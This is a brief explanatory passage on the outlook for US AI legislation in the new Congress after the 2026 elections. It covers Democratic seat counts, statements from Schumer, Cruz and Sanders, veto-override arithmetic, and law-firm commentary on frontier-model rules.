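From January, Democrats will hold about 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on December 1 that the form AI legislation would take was still unclear. A spokeswoman for Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as their leader that day, had promised an ambitious AI program. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reported that Cruz said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the new Congress.

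Trump could veto any bill Democrats pass. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees some room for agreement between the parties on frontier models, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Sanders thinks Trump might still be persuaded, because "he changes his mind every day".
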